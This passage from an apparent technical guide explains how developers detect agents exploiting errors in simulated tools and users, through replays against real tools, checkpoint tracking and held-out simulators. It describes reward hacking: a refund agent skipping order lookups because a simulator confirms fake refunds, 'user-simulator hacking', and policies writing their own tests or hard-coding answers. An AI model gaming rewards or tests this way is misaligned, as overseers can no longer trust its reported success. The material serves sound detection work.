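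Of the three measures, only the false-positive rate counts directly how often a real failure appears as a success. It also helps to explain why simulators tend to flatter weak policies, as *GroundedDream* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) both found for the simulators they set out to improve. Suppose the simulator shows a success for a share s of real successes and a share f of real failures. If a policy's real success rate is p, then

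simulated success = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With the X Square Robot figures, s is 0.90 and f is 0.136. If these held for every policy, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time on the real robot would score 29% in the simulator, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 75%. The weaker policy's score rises because it fails more often, and the simulator counts some of those failures as successes.

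A low false-positive rate isn't enough, because a simulator that never shows a success has a rate of zero. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a simulator trained with every disturbed attempt labelled a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. It became less optimistic, but it separated good actions from bad ones less well than the paper's own method did. Developers should therefore report s alongside f. A simulator can also be wrong when its outcome matches the real one. In one case from *WorldFailBench* (2026), the policy failed while putting an object down, but the simulator showed it failing earlier, while carrying the object.

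None of these matched comparisons measures exploitation, because the policies had not been trained in the simulators being tested. The refund agent in the earlier example was trained in its simulator, and its false-positive rate rises from 11% (6 of 56) at the start to 62% (32 of 52) at step 500.

### What carries over to software tools

Matched comparisons are easier with software than with robots. A developer can often copy a database or restore a saved virtual machine so that the simulated and real attempts start from the same records. X Square Robot's operators returned a robot to the moment before a mistake but could not restore the objects' positions and contacts exactly, so the team treats the two attempts as only approximately matched. Exact resets also let a developer run the real tools twice from the same state to see how often the outcomes differ. Developers can't reset services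 they don't control, such as a search engine or a live payment network, in this way.

A tool simulator built from transcripts of successful calls could miss failures, as the rebuilt ANYmal simulators did, and testing it on more successful transcripts would not reveal the problem. The test set needs to include calls that the real tool rejects, such as refunds for orders that do not exist.

Robot simulators are easier to check than text simulators because their predictions have to obey physics. Singh checked whether the predicted joint angles changed as the predicted joint speeds implied they should. This check needs no recording of what really happened, and across 97 simulators its result had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the simulators' error over 100 steps. In text, no such law connects a customer's name to a date of birth. There is also no natural measure of how wrong a text output is,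 since an order number with one wrong digit may belong to somebody else.

A simulator's outputs can be consistent and still wrong. When Singh used physical consistency to flag when a simulation had gone wrong, it did no better than chance. Software has some consistency rules too. For example, a refund should raise the customer's balance by the amount refunded. But a simulated shop can confirm a refund for a nonexistent order, and then list that order in the customer's history, without breaking any bookkeeping rule. To find the error, the developer has to look up the order in the real database.

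## Replaying simulated trajectories against real tools

A replay tests whether the actions that earned reward in the simulator also work on the real tools. The policy makes no new choices during a replay, so any drop in success must come from simulator errors, grading errors, or chance variation in the real tools.

### The procedure

1. Sample trajectories at random from training. Most of them should be attempts that earned reward, with a smaller sample of attempts that did not.
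2. Restore the real tools, or a copy of them, to the state in which the simulated attempt began.
3. Execute the policy's calls unchanged and record what the real tools return.
4. Grade the real end state, such as the records in the database, by the standard that training was meant to apply.
5. Compare the simulated and real outputs call by call, and find the first difference that could have changed the outcome.

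For example, a refund agent might send a mistyped order number and the simulated payment tool might confirm the refund. To replay this attempt, the developer loads a copy of the shop's database as it stood at the start and sends the same refund request to the real payment tool, which returns an error because the order doesn't exist. The replay still carries out the agent's next action, a message telling the customer that the money is on its way. At the end the database contains no refund, so the attempt is a false success. The first difference that matters between the simulated and real runs is the payment tool's response.

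The replay gap depends on what happens to simulated failures as well as simulated successes. If S is the simulated success rate, q is the share of simulated successes that fail on replay, and r is the share of simulated failures that succeed on replay, then

replay gap = S × q − (1 − S) × r

For the refund agent at step 500, S was 80%, q was 40% and r was assumed to be zero, which gives 32 points. Estimating q from a sample of 100 rewarded trajectories would give a standard error of about 5 points. If all 100 succeeded on replay, q could still be as high as 3%.

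r is often above zero, because simulators also reject calls that the real tool would accept. Liu and colleagues describe a call that submits three wildlife observations by three different observers, about 12 days apart. The working code accepts all three, but some of the models they tested as simulators rejected the call based on a made-up rule. A developer who replayed only the successes would miss these errors.

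The replay has to call the real tool. In some agent software, "replay" instead means looking up each call in a log and returning the stored response. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes such a system, which makes a past run exactly reproducible. For the refund agent, this kind of replay would return the simulator's false confirmation again.

### Restoring the starting state

If the real tools start from different records, a replay can fail for reasons unrelated to the simulator's behaviour. Restoring only the files may not be enough. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' sandboxes, treats a sandbox's state as two linked parts, its files and the memory of its running programs. The coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset their files with Git, a version-control program. This undoes edits to files but does not reset running programs, so a program may hold data that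 no longer matches the files.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, tested simulated versions of the workplace app Lark using 50 recorded interactions with the real app, 25 successful and 25 failed. For each interaction, they worked out which records must have existed beforehand and loaded them into the simulator. Otherwise, a simulator with sound logic could have failed just because it lacked a particular user ID.

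They then compared two simulators written by a language model. The one based only on Lark's documentation accepted 8 of the 25 failed interactions and rejected 13 of the 25 successful ones. The other, based on recorded calls that included deliberately invalid ones, accepted only 1 failed interaction and rejected only 2 successful ones. This test ran real calls in the simulator, so it could not detect calls that a policy had learned to make only because the simulator accepted them. Testing for exploitation requires running the policy's simulated calls against the real tool, restored to the state in which the simulated attempt began.

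That can be difficult when a language model invents the records during the attempt. The simulated airline customer described earlier wasn't in any database, so replaying that attempt on the real system would fail at the first lookup. The developer could add the invented customer to a copy of the database, but adding every record the simulator mentioned would also add the nonexistent order that the refund agent exploited. It is safer to choose the starting records before the simulated attempt, give them to the simulator, and load the same records for the replay.

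### Values that differ on every run

Even a real trajectory may not replay exactly on the tools that produced it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, using a coding agent that repaired bugs in open-source software. They started each replay in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, and re-executed the agent's commands in order. After every command, they compared the output, return code, list of changed files and state of the code repository with the recording.

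Before the first agent run, they wrote 26 rules for ignoring values that normally vary, such as timestamps, temporary file paths and process numbers. Even so, only 70 of the 94 trajectories replayed exactly. The other 24 printed values that varied from run to run.

This experiment used no simulator, so even a perfect simulator might do no better on the same tasks. But a changed output doesn't necessarily change the grade, so the 26% that failed to replay exactly is not the share of successes that would fail on replay. Developers can measure that share by replaying some successful real trajectories on the real tools. If 5% of those fail, a similar failure rate among simulated trajectories is no evidence against the simulator.

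Shen and colleagues discarded trajectories that did not match because they needed the exact state for later experiments. A developer testing a simulator shouldn't do this, since the mismatches may be the errors the test is meant to find. It is better to use real trajectories to identify the tasks that replay reliably, then keep every simulated trajectory for those tasks.

Generated identifiers, such as the booking reference in the earlier suitcase example, need different treatment because later calls may use them. The developer can replace the simulated reference with the real one wherever the policy used it and leave the rest of the replay unchanged.

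But substitution can hide errors. If the policy used an order number that the simulator had made up, replacing it with a valid number would make the replay succeed when it should fail. The developer should therefore substitute a value only if the real tool returned one in the same field of the output from the same call. If the real call returned an error, there is nothing to substitute, and the later call should fail. Reporting the results with and without substitution shows how much substitution changes them.

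Other outputs change because the world changes. *Firefly* (2026), a method for generating training data from real tools, cites weather and stock services, whose outputs for the same input change over time, and fortune-telling services, which return a random output on every call. A task whose correct answer came from last week's share price may be impossible to grade today.

*Firefly* deals with this by storing real outputs and prioritizing them during simulation. A replay could use such a store for calls that only read information. But when a call differs in meaning from the recorded ones, *Firefly*'s simulator returns an error, which in a replay would look like evidence of a false success. The developer has to count such calls as unknown or send them to the live service.

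### Actions that cannot be undone

Developers can't replay thousands of refunds on a live payment system. For tools they control, they usually run the real software on a copy of the data. For outside services, they need test accounts. Wang and colleagues set these up for 12 kinds of personal service, including Lark, Instagram and Notion, to record real responses without touching anyone's own data.

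Neither arrangement exactly matches the live tool. A payment provider's test system might skip fraud checks, so a replay there would miss an exploit that those checks would have blocked. A replica that a developer or language model wrote from scratch is another simulator with its own errors. A successful replay is stronger evidence that the trajectory would work on the live tool when the copy matches that tool more closely.

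Restoring a saved copy also does not change anything outside it. *ACRFence* (2026) examines this problem for agents that resume from a saved point after making a payment or sending a message. In its experiments, the agents made different tool calls after resuming, which got past services' checks for duplicate requests. Those checks are more likely to catch a second run of an unchanged replay, because it repeats the same calls. If the policy makes new choices, a second run could send another payment that looks like a separate request.

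### Which difference matters

The simulated and real outputs will often differ in many places, but most differences will be harmless. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists several levels for comparing two runs: the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, the call arguments, and the results. A replay that leaves the calls unchanged keeps the tools, their order and their arguments the same, so only the results and the final outcome can differ.

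Some of those differences are only in format, such as the order of fields in a structured output. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends removing these deliberately, but warns against dropping fields just to improve the agreement score. For example, a changed account number is usually meaningful even if every other character matches.

Textual similarity is a poor guide to whether a difference between two tool outputs matters. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took pages from WebShop, a mock shopping site, and removed either the one product the agent needed next or products irrelevant to its task. On a standard word-overlap score, the first page was more similar to the original (0.96) than the second (0.80). A language model acting as judge also rated the first page as closer to the original.

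In their own measure, a separate, fixed language model calculates how probable the agent's recorded next action is after the real output and after the simulated one. If the two probabilities are similar, the difference between the outputs probably did not affect the agent's choice. The measure gave a score of 0.76 (1 is best) when the irrelevant products were missing and 0.10 when the needed product was missing.

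The same calculation would flag the refund agent's false confirmation, because the agent would probably tell the customer that the money is on its way if the tool confirmed the refund, but probably not if the tool rejected it. But the measure can't detect an error in records that the policy hasn't seen. Liu and colleagues found that simulators often return the right message but get the records behind it wrong. The developer should therefore compare the records as well as the outputs after each call, where possible.

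Asking a language model to read the transcript and identify the decisive step takes less compute but is unreliable. Shen and colleagues had four leading models mark the first mistake in 47 failed coding runs. They restarted the agent at least 16 times from just before and just after each marked step and compared how often it succeeded. At 64 of the 95 marked steps, the agent's success rate did not drop. The study looked at the agent's own mistakes, not simulator errors, but the result suggests that developers should also test a suspicious tool output by running something rather than relying on a model's reading of the transcript.

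### Letting the policy continue

The developer can let the policy take over at the first difference that matters, instead of executing the remaining actions unchanged. The policy receives the history up to that call, with the real output in place of the simulated one, and uses its remaining steps on the real tools. The developer also needs to replace any invented values earlier in the history with real ones, or the policy may act on them later.

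One continuation is not enough, because the policy's choices are partly random. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that can replace any output in a recorded run and let the agent continue many times, which gives a range of outcomes with a confidence interval. The standard error of the success rate is at most 18 percentage points with 8 continuations and at most 9 with 32. The paper's demonstrations use mocked tools and leave out real ones with side effects, so they avoid the problem of irreversible actions.

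For the refund agent, replaying the trajectory unchanged shows that the simulator rewarded actions that did not work with the real tools. Letting the agent continue after the rejection shows how much harm the error would do in use, since the agent may recover.

A developer can also compare the agent's success rate just before and just after the disputed call. Suppose the agent succeeds in 70% of continuations from before the refund request. If it still succeeds in 70% after the real system rejects the request, the simulator's error concealed a mistake that the agent could repair. If the real system had instead matched the request to another customer's order and paid the refund, success might fall to 10%, because the agent cannot take the money back.

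The results are harder to interpret when several outputs differ. Continuing from an early difference also lets the policy redo every later choice, so the early difference may seem important only because the policy happened to avoid a later mistake. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

Continuing also takes much more computation. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run to trace how its chance of success changed from step to step. An unchanged replay needs only one run, so it is more practical for checking large numbers of training trajectories. The developer can then use continuations on a few of the false successes.

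In Gecko, the system for trying out tool calls in simulation, Zhang and colleagues give the agent a successful simulated trajectory as guidance. The agent then starts the task again with real tools, checking and updating any simulated values. Success in this second attempt doesn't show that the simulated actions would have worked, since the agent may have corrected them.

### Seven agents in four text environments

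*From Word to World* reports replay results for many agents and tasks from Li and colleagues' tests of language models as simulators. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict what four text environments would return. The environments were ALFWorld, SciWorld (the game about school science experiments), TextWorld (a set of text adventures), and WebShop. They collected 40,000 trajectories from GPT-4o for each of the first three and 70,000 for WebShop, and kept the failed attempts so the simulators would also learn what happens when an action goes wrong.

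Seven agents then attempted up to 200 test tasks per environment, both in the simulators and in the real environments. The agents were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues also replayed the simulated actions in the real environments. Their main measure was the consistency ratio, which is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they acted directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means actions chosen in the simulator succeed in the real environment as often as actions chosen there.

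The averages for the Qwen simulator were as follows.

| Environment | Simulated success | Replayed success | Fresh real success | Consistency ratio | Replay gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 58.2% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 0.96 | −1.0 points |
| SciWorld | 42.1% | 41.1% | 45.4% | 0.91 | +1.0 points |
| TextWorld | 99.9% | 91.6% | 99.5% | 0.92 | +8.3 points |
| WebShop | 21.8% | 20.1% | 30.2% | 0.67 | +1.7 points |

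WebShop had by far the lowest ratio but a replay gap of less than 2 points. Agents succeeded less often in the simulated shop than in the real one, and replaying their simulated trajectories in the real shop barely lowered the success rate. The simulator's main fault was therefore making the tasks harder. It had no product catalogue to search, so it made up the results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

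TextWorld had a much better ratio and the largest replay gap. Most of the gap came from two agents, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both succeeded in every simulated attempt, but GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 69% of the replays and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 76%. Both succeeded in at least 97% of fresh attempts in the real game.

In these experiments the simulator also graded each attempt by predicting whether it had succeeded. Some false successes may therefore have occurred because the simulator simulated every event correctly but marked the task complete too early. To separate these grading errors from errors in the simulated events, a developer could apply the real environment's success test to the simulated records, if the simulator keeps any.

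### What the consistency ratio leaves out

The consistency ratio does not include simulated success, so it can be close to 1 even when many simulated successes are false. GPT-4-turbo's results in SciWorld are an example, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's show the opposite problem. Both sets of results come from the same Qwen simulator.

| Agent | Simulated success | Replayed success | Fresh real success | Consistency ratio | Replay gap |
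|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 50.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% | 0.99 | +13.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.6% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 0.88 | −12.3 points |

At least 13% of GPT-4-turbo's attempts, and more than a quarter of its simulated successes, were false successes, even though its ratio was a nearly perfect 0.99. The true number may be higher, because any simulated failures that succeeded on replay would have cancelled some of them out. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the simulator recorded a failure in at least 12% of attempts whose actions worked in the real game. Its ratio was lower than GPT-4-turbo's, even though its simulated score was too low rather than too high.

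The ratio can also stay the same when the simulator changes. In a smaller experiment with SciWorld, Li and colleagues trained one simulator on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 from each of four agents. GPT-4.1, which was not one of the four, had a replayed success of 36.4% with both simulators, so its ratio was 0.84 with both. But its simulated success was 28.7% with the first and 52.3% with the second, so the replay gap went from −8 points to +16. Li and colleagues recommend varied training data partly because it raised the average ratio for agents outside the training data from 0.83 to 0.91. For those agents, average simulated success rose by almost 18 points and replayed success by less than half a point.

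Exploitation could produce the same pattern during training. If a policy's simulated success rose from 50% to 80% while its replayed success and fresh real success both stayed at 37%, the consistency ratio would remain at 1.

Huang and colleagues use a stricter version, the pairwise consistency ratio, which is the share of tasks solved in a fresh real run that the agent also solves on replay. In one WebShop test with a Qwen simulator, an agent based on Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 200 tasks (14.5%) in the real shop and 24 (12%) on replay, so the ordinary ratio was 0.83. The agent solved only 10 of the tasks in both runs, so the pairwise ratio was 0.34.

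The pairwise ratio prevents success on one task from substituting for success on another. However, it still leaves out simulated success and ignores every task that the agent fails in its fresh real run. False successes could raise a policy's simulated score most on those tasks, because the policy has no real success on them.

Counting the disagreements task by task avoids these problems. Huang and colleagues did this for TextWorld. The smallest agent they report, Qwen3-0.6B, solved none of the 200 tasks in the real environment but appeared to solve 85 in a simulator. After they retrained the simulator to preserve the next actions that agents had taken in the real environment, the number of false successes fell to 19. GPT-5 solved all 200 tasks in both the real environment and the original simulator, so testing with GPT-5 alone would have revealed no false successes.

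### One unsupported command

The largest replay gap in these studies is the 94 points described earlier, which Long and colleagues measured on 100 ALFWorld tasks. Their simulator was a language model given instructions but no training for the role.

Their worked example shows how one error can spoil a whole attempt. The agent's task is to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table, and it can carry only one object at a time. At turn 17 it is holding tissue box 2.

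| Turn | Agent's action | Simulated result | Result on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Put box 2 on the table, using `put` | The box is on the table | Nothing happens |
| 19 | Take box 3 from the dresser | The agent is holding box 3 | Nothing happens, because the agent still has box 2 |
| 21 | Put box 3 on the table, using `put` | The task is complete | Nothing happens |

The simulator's output at turn 19 also differed from the real one, but it followed logically from accepting `put` at turn 17, because an agent with empty hands could have picked up box 3. Comparing the outputs one by one would count three errors. Correcting how the simulator handles `put` would remove all three, so the procedure looks for the first difference that matters.

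Most ALFWorld tasks require the agent to put something somewhere, so the simulator wrongly accepting `put` commands could explain much of the 94-point gap. Long and colleagues do not report how many of the false successes involved `put`.

Their own simulator, Trace2Env, uses a reference file that a language model compiled from 40 recorded games. The file contains rules, examples of real responses and the conditions under which commands fail. Trace2Env also keeps a record of the current state and checks each proposed change against it. In the tissue-box task, Trace2Env let the agent discover the valid command, `move`. The agent finished at turn 29, and the same actions also completed the task on replay.

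Over the 100 tasks, Trace2Env gave 88% simulated success and 85% replayed success, so the replay gap fell from 94 points to 3. The improvement was smaller on 40 SciWorld tasks, where the instructed model gave 92.5% simulated and 45% replayed success, and Trace2Env gave 87.5% and 60%. Simulated success was lower with Trace2Env in both environments because it rejected actions that the instructed model had accepted. A developer who chose the simulator with the higher simulated success would therefore have picked the worse one.

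Neither Long and colleagues nor Li and colleagues had trained the agents in the simulators where they measured these gaps. The agent in the ALFWorld example used `put` because it was a reasonable guess, and the simulator accepted it. False successes can therefore be common before training has rewarded any of them.

Training in that simulator would not necessarily have increased the use of `put` either. Because 97% of attempts succeeded, almost all would have earned the same reward, and an attempt that used `move` would presumably have succeeded too. Training would therefore have done little to favor one command over the other. The refund agent's shortcut is different because skipping the lookup succeeded more often in the simulator than doing it.

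## Tracking simulated and real success across training checkpoints

A replay test measures the gap between simulated and real success at one point in training. To learn whether training is widening that gap, the developer has to repeat the measurement as training goes on.

### The procedure

1. Before training, reserve a set of tasks that the policy will not train on, with starting records that load into both the simulator and the real tools.
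2. Save checkpoints at fixed intervals, such as every 100 training steps, starting with the untrained policy at step 0.
3. Run each checkpoint on the reserved tasks in the simulator and on the real tools, with the same settings and the same grader.
4. Plot both success rates against the number of training steps.

The warning sign is simulated success that keeps rising while real success stalls or falls.

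The reward logged during training can't replace the simulated curve. It comes from the training tasks, so it can rise because the policy has memorised them, and it may also include partial credit. If the simulated and real curves both use the same tasks held out of training, memorisation can't explain a gap between them.

The real curve can use fresh runs, which indicate how the agent would do once deployed, or replays, which reveal how many simulated successes were false. With replays, the refund agent from the earlier example might produce these invented results:

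| Training step | Simulated success | Replayed success | Replay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| 100 | 59% | 52% | 7 points |
| 200 | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| 300 | 72% | 56% | 16 points |
| 400 | 77% | 52% | 25 points |
| 500 | 80% | 48% | 32 points |

Replayed success rose by 13 points in the first 200 steps and then fell by 9. Comparing only the first and last rows would show a 4-point gain and miss the decline. A developer who saw only the simulated curve would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

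### Training with a predictable customer

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of tracking to study a simulated customer. In LOGIGEN, language models write customer-service tasks and working databases for them. The agent's tool calls run on the database, which rejects any change that breaks the company's rules. The reward depends on how far the agent's actions move the records towards a target state. Only the customer is simulated, by DeepSeek-V3.2.

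The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with this customer at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its replies nearly the same every time, and once at 1.0, which makes them more varied. They then tested checkpoints from both runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 again playing the customer and also with GPT-4.1, which neither run had used in training.

The low-temperature run earned more training reward and reached its plateau sooner. Its scores stayed high throughout training when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer, its retail score peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The high-temperature run earned less training reward, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the low-temperature run's.

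An agent can benefit from a simulated customer's errors even when its tools are real, which Zeng and colleagues call "user-simulator hacking". For example, phrasing a question a certain way might get DeepSeek-V3.2 to give hints that a real customer would not. Such tricks would be less reliable at the higher temperature, just as exploits were in the noisier Doom simulators.

The experiment is the clearest example of the warning sign in a language-model agent, but it is limited as evidence about simulated tools. Every tool call was really executed, so the agent could not have earned reward from false tool output. The test customer was also simulated, and the agent's success with real people might have changed differently across checkpoints.

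Ordinary overfitting could have produced the same result. A customer simulated at a temperature of 0.1 sends a narrow range of messages, and a policy trained only on those may get worse at handling others. This could happen even if the customer's replies were entirely realistic and the policy never gained reward from an error. Zeng and colleagues describe the possible tricks only in general terms, so telling the two explanations apart would require a test of the cause. The higher training reward doesn't show which is right either, because a predictable customer may simply be easier to serve.

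The main LOGIGEN result has a related weakness. The best model succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, while several rival agents in the same comparison faced GPT-4.1. The main model was trained at the safer temperature of 1.0, but a test with GPT-4.1 would have shown whether its score depended on the simulator it had trained with.

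### Testing on a simulator that training did not use

GPT-4.1 served here as a held-out simulator, which developers use to test the policy but never to train it. Developers can use one when real tools or people are unavailable. If a behaviour works only because of a quirk in the training simulator, it should fail on a simulator without that quirk.

The two simulators may give different success rates even before training. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one GPT-4o agent on 115 retail tasks with four models playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The relevant measure, as with the replay gap, is therefore how much the difference has grown since step 0.

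In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) checked a held-out simulator against people. They trained one assistant with a language model told to play the user, and another with a model fine-tuned on messages that people had sent to chatbots. The held-out simulator was a third model, fine-tuned on a separate set of such messages. Language models graded the conversations out of 100, and 283 people doing writing tasks chose between two assistants' replies at each turn.

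| Training simulator | Gain over untrained assistant, own simulator | Gain, held-out simulator | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | +20.0 points | +11.9 points | 50.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on human messages | +21.6 points | +21.7 points | 58.1% |

The held-out simulator correctly favoured the second assistant. It also showed that about 8 of the 20 points the first assistant gained depended on its training simulator. The other 12 points look like a real improvement, but people did not prefer that assistant to the untrained one.

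The graders may explain part of this discrepancy. The two models that graded these tests had also supplied the reward in training, so an assistant that had learned to produce responses they score highly would do well with any simulated user. The developer has to change the grader as well as the simulator to detect this. The people also had a narrower range of tasks, and a preference isn't directly comparable to a score.

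In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user of the same name on human conversations, some of which came with people's own accounts of why they had sent each message. They trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both on eight kinds of task with nine held-out simulated users. The MIMESIS-trained agent averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the other, and scored higher with every test user, by between 1.5 and 4.6 points.

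A third agent also trained on coaching notes based on MIMESIS's private reasoning about the agent's replies. Its average with the nine held-out simulated users rose to 31.1, although the notes could have made it more dependent on MIMESIS.

With nine test users, the result is unlikely to depend on one unusual user. But this does not make up for a lack of repeated training runs. If one agent happened to come out of training better than the other, it would probably do better with all nine users. The users are also all language models, so they may share errors.

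### Errors that simulators share

A held-out simulator can't reveal exploitation of an error it shares with the training simulator. If both simulators confirm refunds for orders that don't exist, success will rise in both while the refund agent learns to skip looking up the order.

Simulated customers share some errors. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. These simulators tended to volunteer more information and complain less than people did. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

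Phan and colleagues report a larger difference. Their GPT-5.5 agent had success rates of 82% to 84% with three newer simulators, compared with a human rate of 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues had measured the same human rate for GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from that earlier study, part of the difference reflects GPT-5.5 being a stronger agent than GPT-5.2.

An agent trained with such customers might stop asking clarifying questions, because the customer always volunteers the answers. Another general-purpose model would probably volunteer them too, so the problem would appear only with people.

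*ODYSSIM*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), attributes the similarity to the training that makes language models helpful and also gives them a uniform, agreeable style. If that is right, switching to another company's assistant will remove few of the shared errors. The team instead trained a model called OSim on records of human behaviour, starting from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. On τ-bench, OSim's reactions to the agent matched people's about as closely as different groups of people matched one another, although reactions are only one aspect of a customer's behaviour.

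Simulators that learn from human data also have faults. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, the agent succeeded less often with each of four specialised simulators than with people, which the researchers attributed to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. One of them, trained by Naous and colleagues on real conversations, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A fall in success with such a simulator may therefore result from the simulator's errors rather than a fault in the policy.

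A held-out simulator still helps more if its errors differ from the training simulator's. A gain that appears with both an overly helpful simulated customer and a difficult one is less likely to depend on the faults of either. For tools, the held-out simulator might be a small code replica with a real table of orders. Zhou and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators can't replace a check with people if the claim is about real users.

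A high realism score is a poor basis for choosing a held-out simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal or telling the user to approve broken work. None of the four published scoring methods they tested detected more than six of the faults. When every user in a group approved broken work, all the measures from one method, VISTA, almost always scored that group above a normal one. A developer who relied on those scores could choose a held-out simulator that accepts the failures it is supposed to reveal.

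It is more informative to check whether a candidate simulator rejects calls that the real tool is known to reject.

### How many real attempts a test needs

Real success rates are noisy, and a small test can easily miss a fall. If two checkpoints both succeed about 60% of the time and each makes n independent attempts, the difference between their measured rates has this standard error:

standard error = √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n)

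The next table gives the chance that a conventional test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, will detect a true change.

| Real attempts per checkpoint | Standard error | Chance of detecting a 10-point change | Chance of detecting a 5-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 points | 30% | 11% |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 82% | 30% |
| 1,600 | 1.7 points | over 99% | 82% |

With 100 real attempts per checkpoint, a developer would miss a 10-point fall in the real success rate more often than not. Testing ten checkpoints with 400 attempts each takes 4,000 real attempts, about 1% of the number in a single pass through the CM2 training data. The simulated success rates are noisy too, but simulated attempts are easy to run in much larger numbers.

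Giving both checkpoints the same tasks reduces the noise, because neither can get an easier set by luck. Only the tasks on which they disagree then matter. If the earlier checkpoint alone solves a share a of the tasks, and the later one alone solves a share b, the standard error becomes

standard error = √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

For example, suppose success falls from 60% to 50% between two checkpoints, with a = 15% of tasks changing from success to failure and b = 5% changing from failure to success. If both checkpoints run the same 100 tasks, the standard error of the change is 4.4 points. If each runs a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error is 7.0 points, and reducing it to 4.4 would take about 260 tasks per checkpoint. Using the same tasks helps less when the checkpoints disagree on more of them.

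Repeated runs by Seshadri and colleagues suggest that reusing the same tasks can reduce noise substantially. They ran the agent three times on the same 115 tasks with each of four simulated customers, and the standard deviation of its success rate ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points. If each run had used 115 new tasks, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 4 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation, but all four were below 4 points.

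Attempting 400 different tasks is better than attempting each of 100 tasks four times. Repeated attempts reduce the noise from the policy's random choices, but they add no information about tasks outside the 100.

### Repeated tests and the choice of a checkpoint

The more often a developer tests, the more likely at least one test will give a false alarm. With ten independent tests and a 5% risk at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If every test compares a new checkpoint with the same starting checkpoint, the tests are not independent and the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

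One remedy is to set a stricter threshold before training starts. Dividing the 5% risk among ten tests raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 2.8. With 400 separate tasks per checkpoint, that is nearly 10 points, so any one test would detect a true 10-point fall only about half the time. If the checkpoints shared the 400 tasks and their results differed as in the example above, the threshold would be about 6 points, and a single test would detect the fall 96% of the time.

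The developer can also treat the first alarm as provisional, run both checkpoints on a second reserved set of tasks, and stop training only if real success has fallen there too. The developer needs to set this rule before the first test, or they may be tempted to keep testing until they get the result they want.

Comparing the latest checkpoint with the best one so far is especially misleading. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60% and each attempts 100 separate tasks, the highest measured rate will average about 67.5%. A policy whose real success never changed will often appear to peak and then lose 7 or 8 points. Chance may have exaggerated the fall in the LOGIGEN retail score in this way, although the scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no similar fall.

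Developers can reasonably use the real scores to choose which checkpoint to deploy. But this selection inflates the chosen checkpoint's real score, just as it would a simulated one, so they can no longer use that score to estimate real performance.

Using the same real tasks to guide changes to the training does more lasting damage. If the developer adjusts the simulator whenever the gap between simulated and real success widens, and keeps the adjustments that narrow it, this will fix the errors that affect those tasks and leave others in place. The two success curves may then stay close together on those tasks while the policy exploits the remaining errors elsewhere.

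The developer can avoid this by splitting the real tasks into three sets: one for monitoring and adjusting training, one for choosing a checkpoint, and one for a single final test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* similarly recommends using separate human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it.

### How often to test

How often to test depends on how quickly exploitation spreads and how predictable its timing is. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the timing of a related problem, the exploitation of loopholes in the grader, in 325 training runs on coding tasks. In most runs, the policy could write its own test function, and the grader accepted any code that passed it. In the others, the policy could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the problem statement.

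They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half the attempts use the loophole. They trained each of eight set-ups ten times with different random seeds, then repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. One group's median onset differed from the other's by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the least predictable set-up. If the median onset were step 150, a 23.5% difference would be about 35 steps. Single runs would vary more than medians do.

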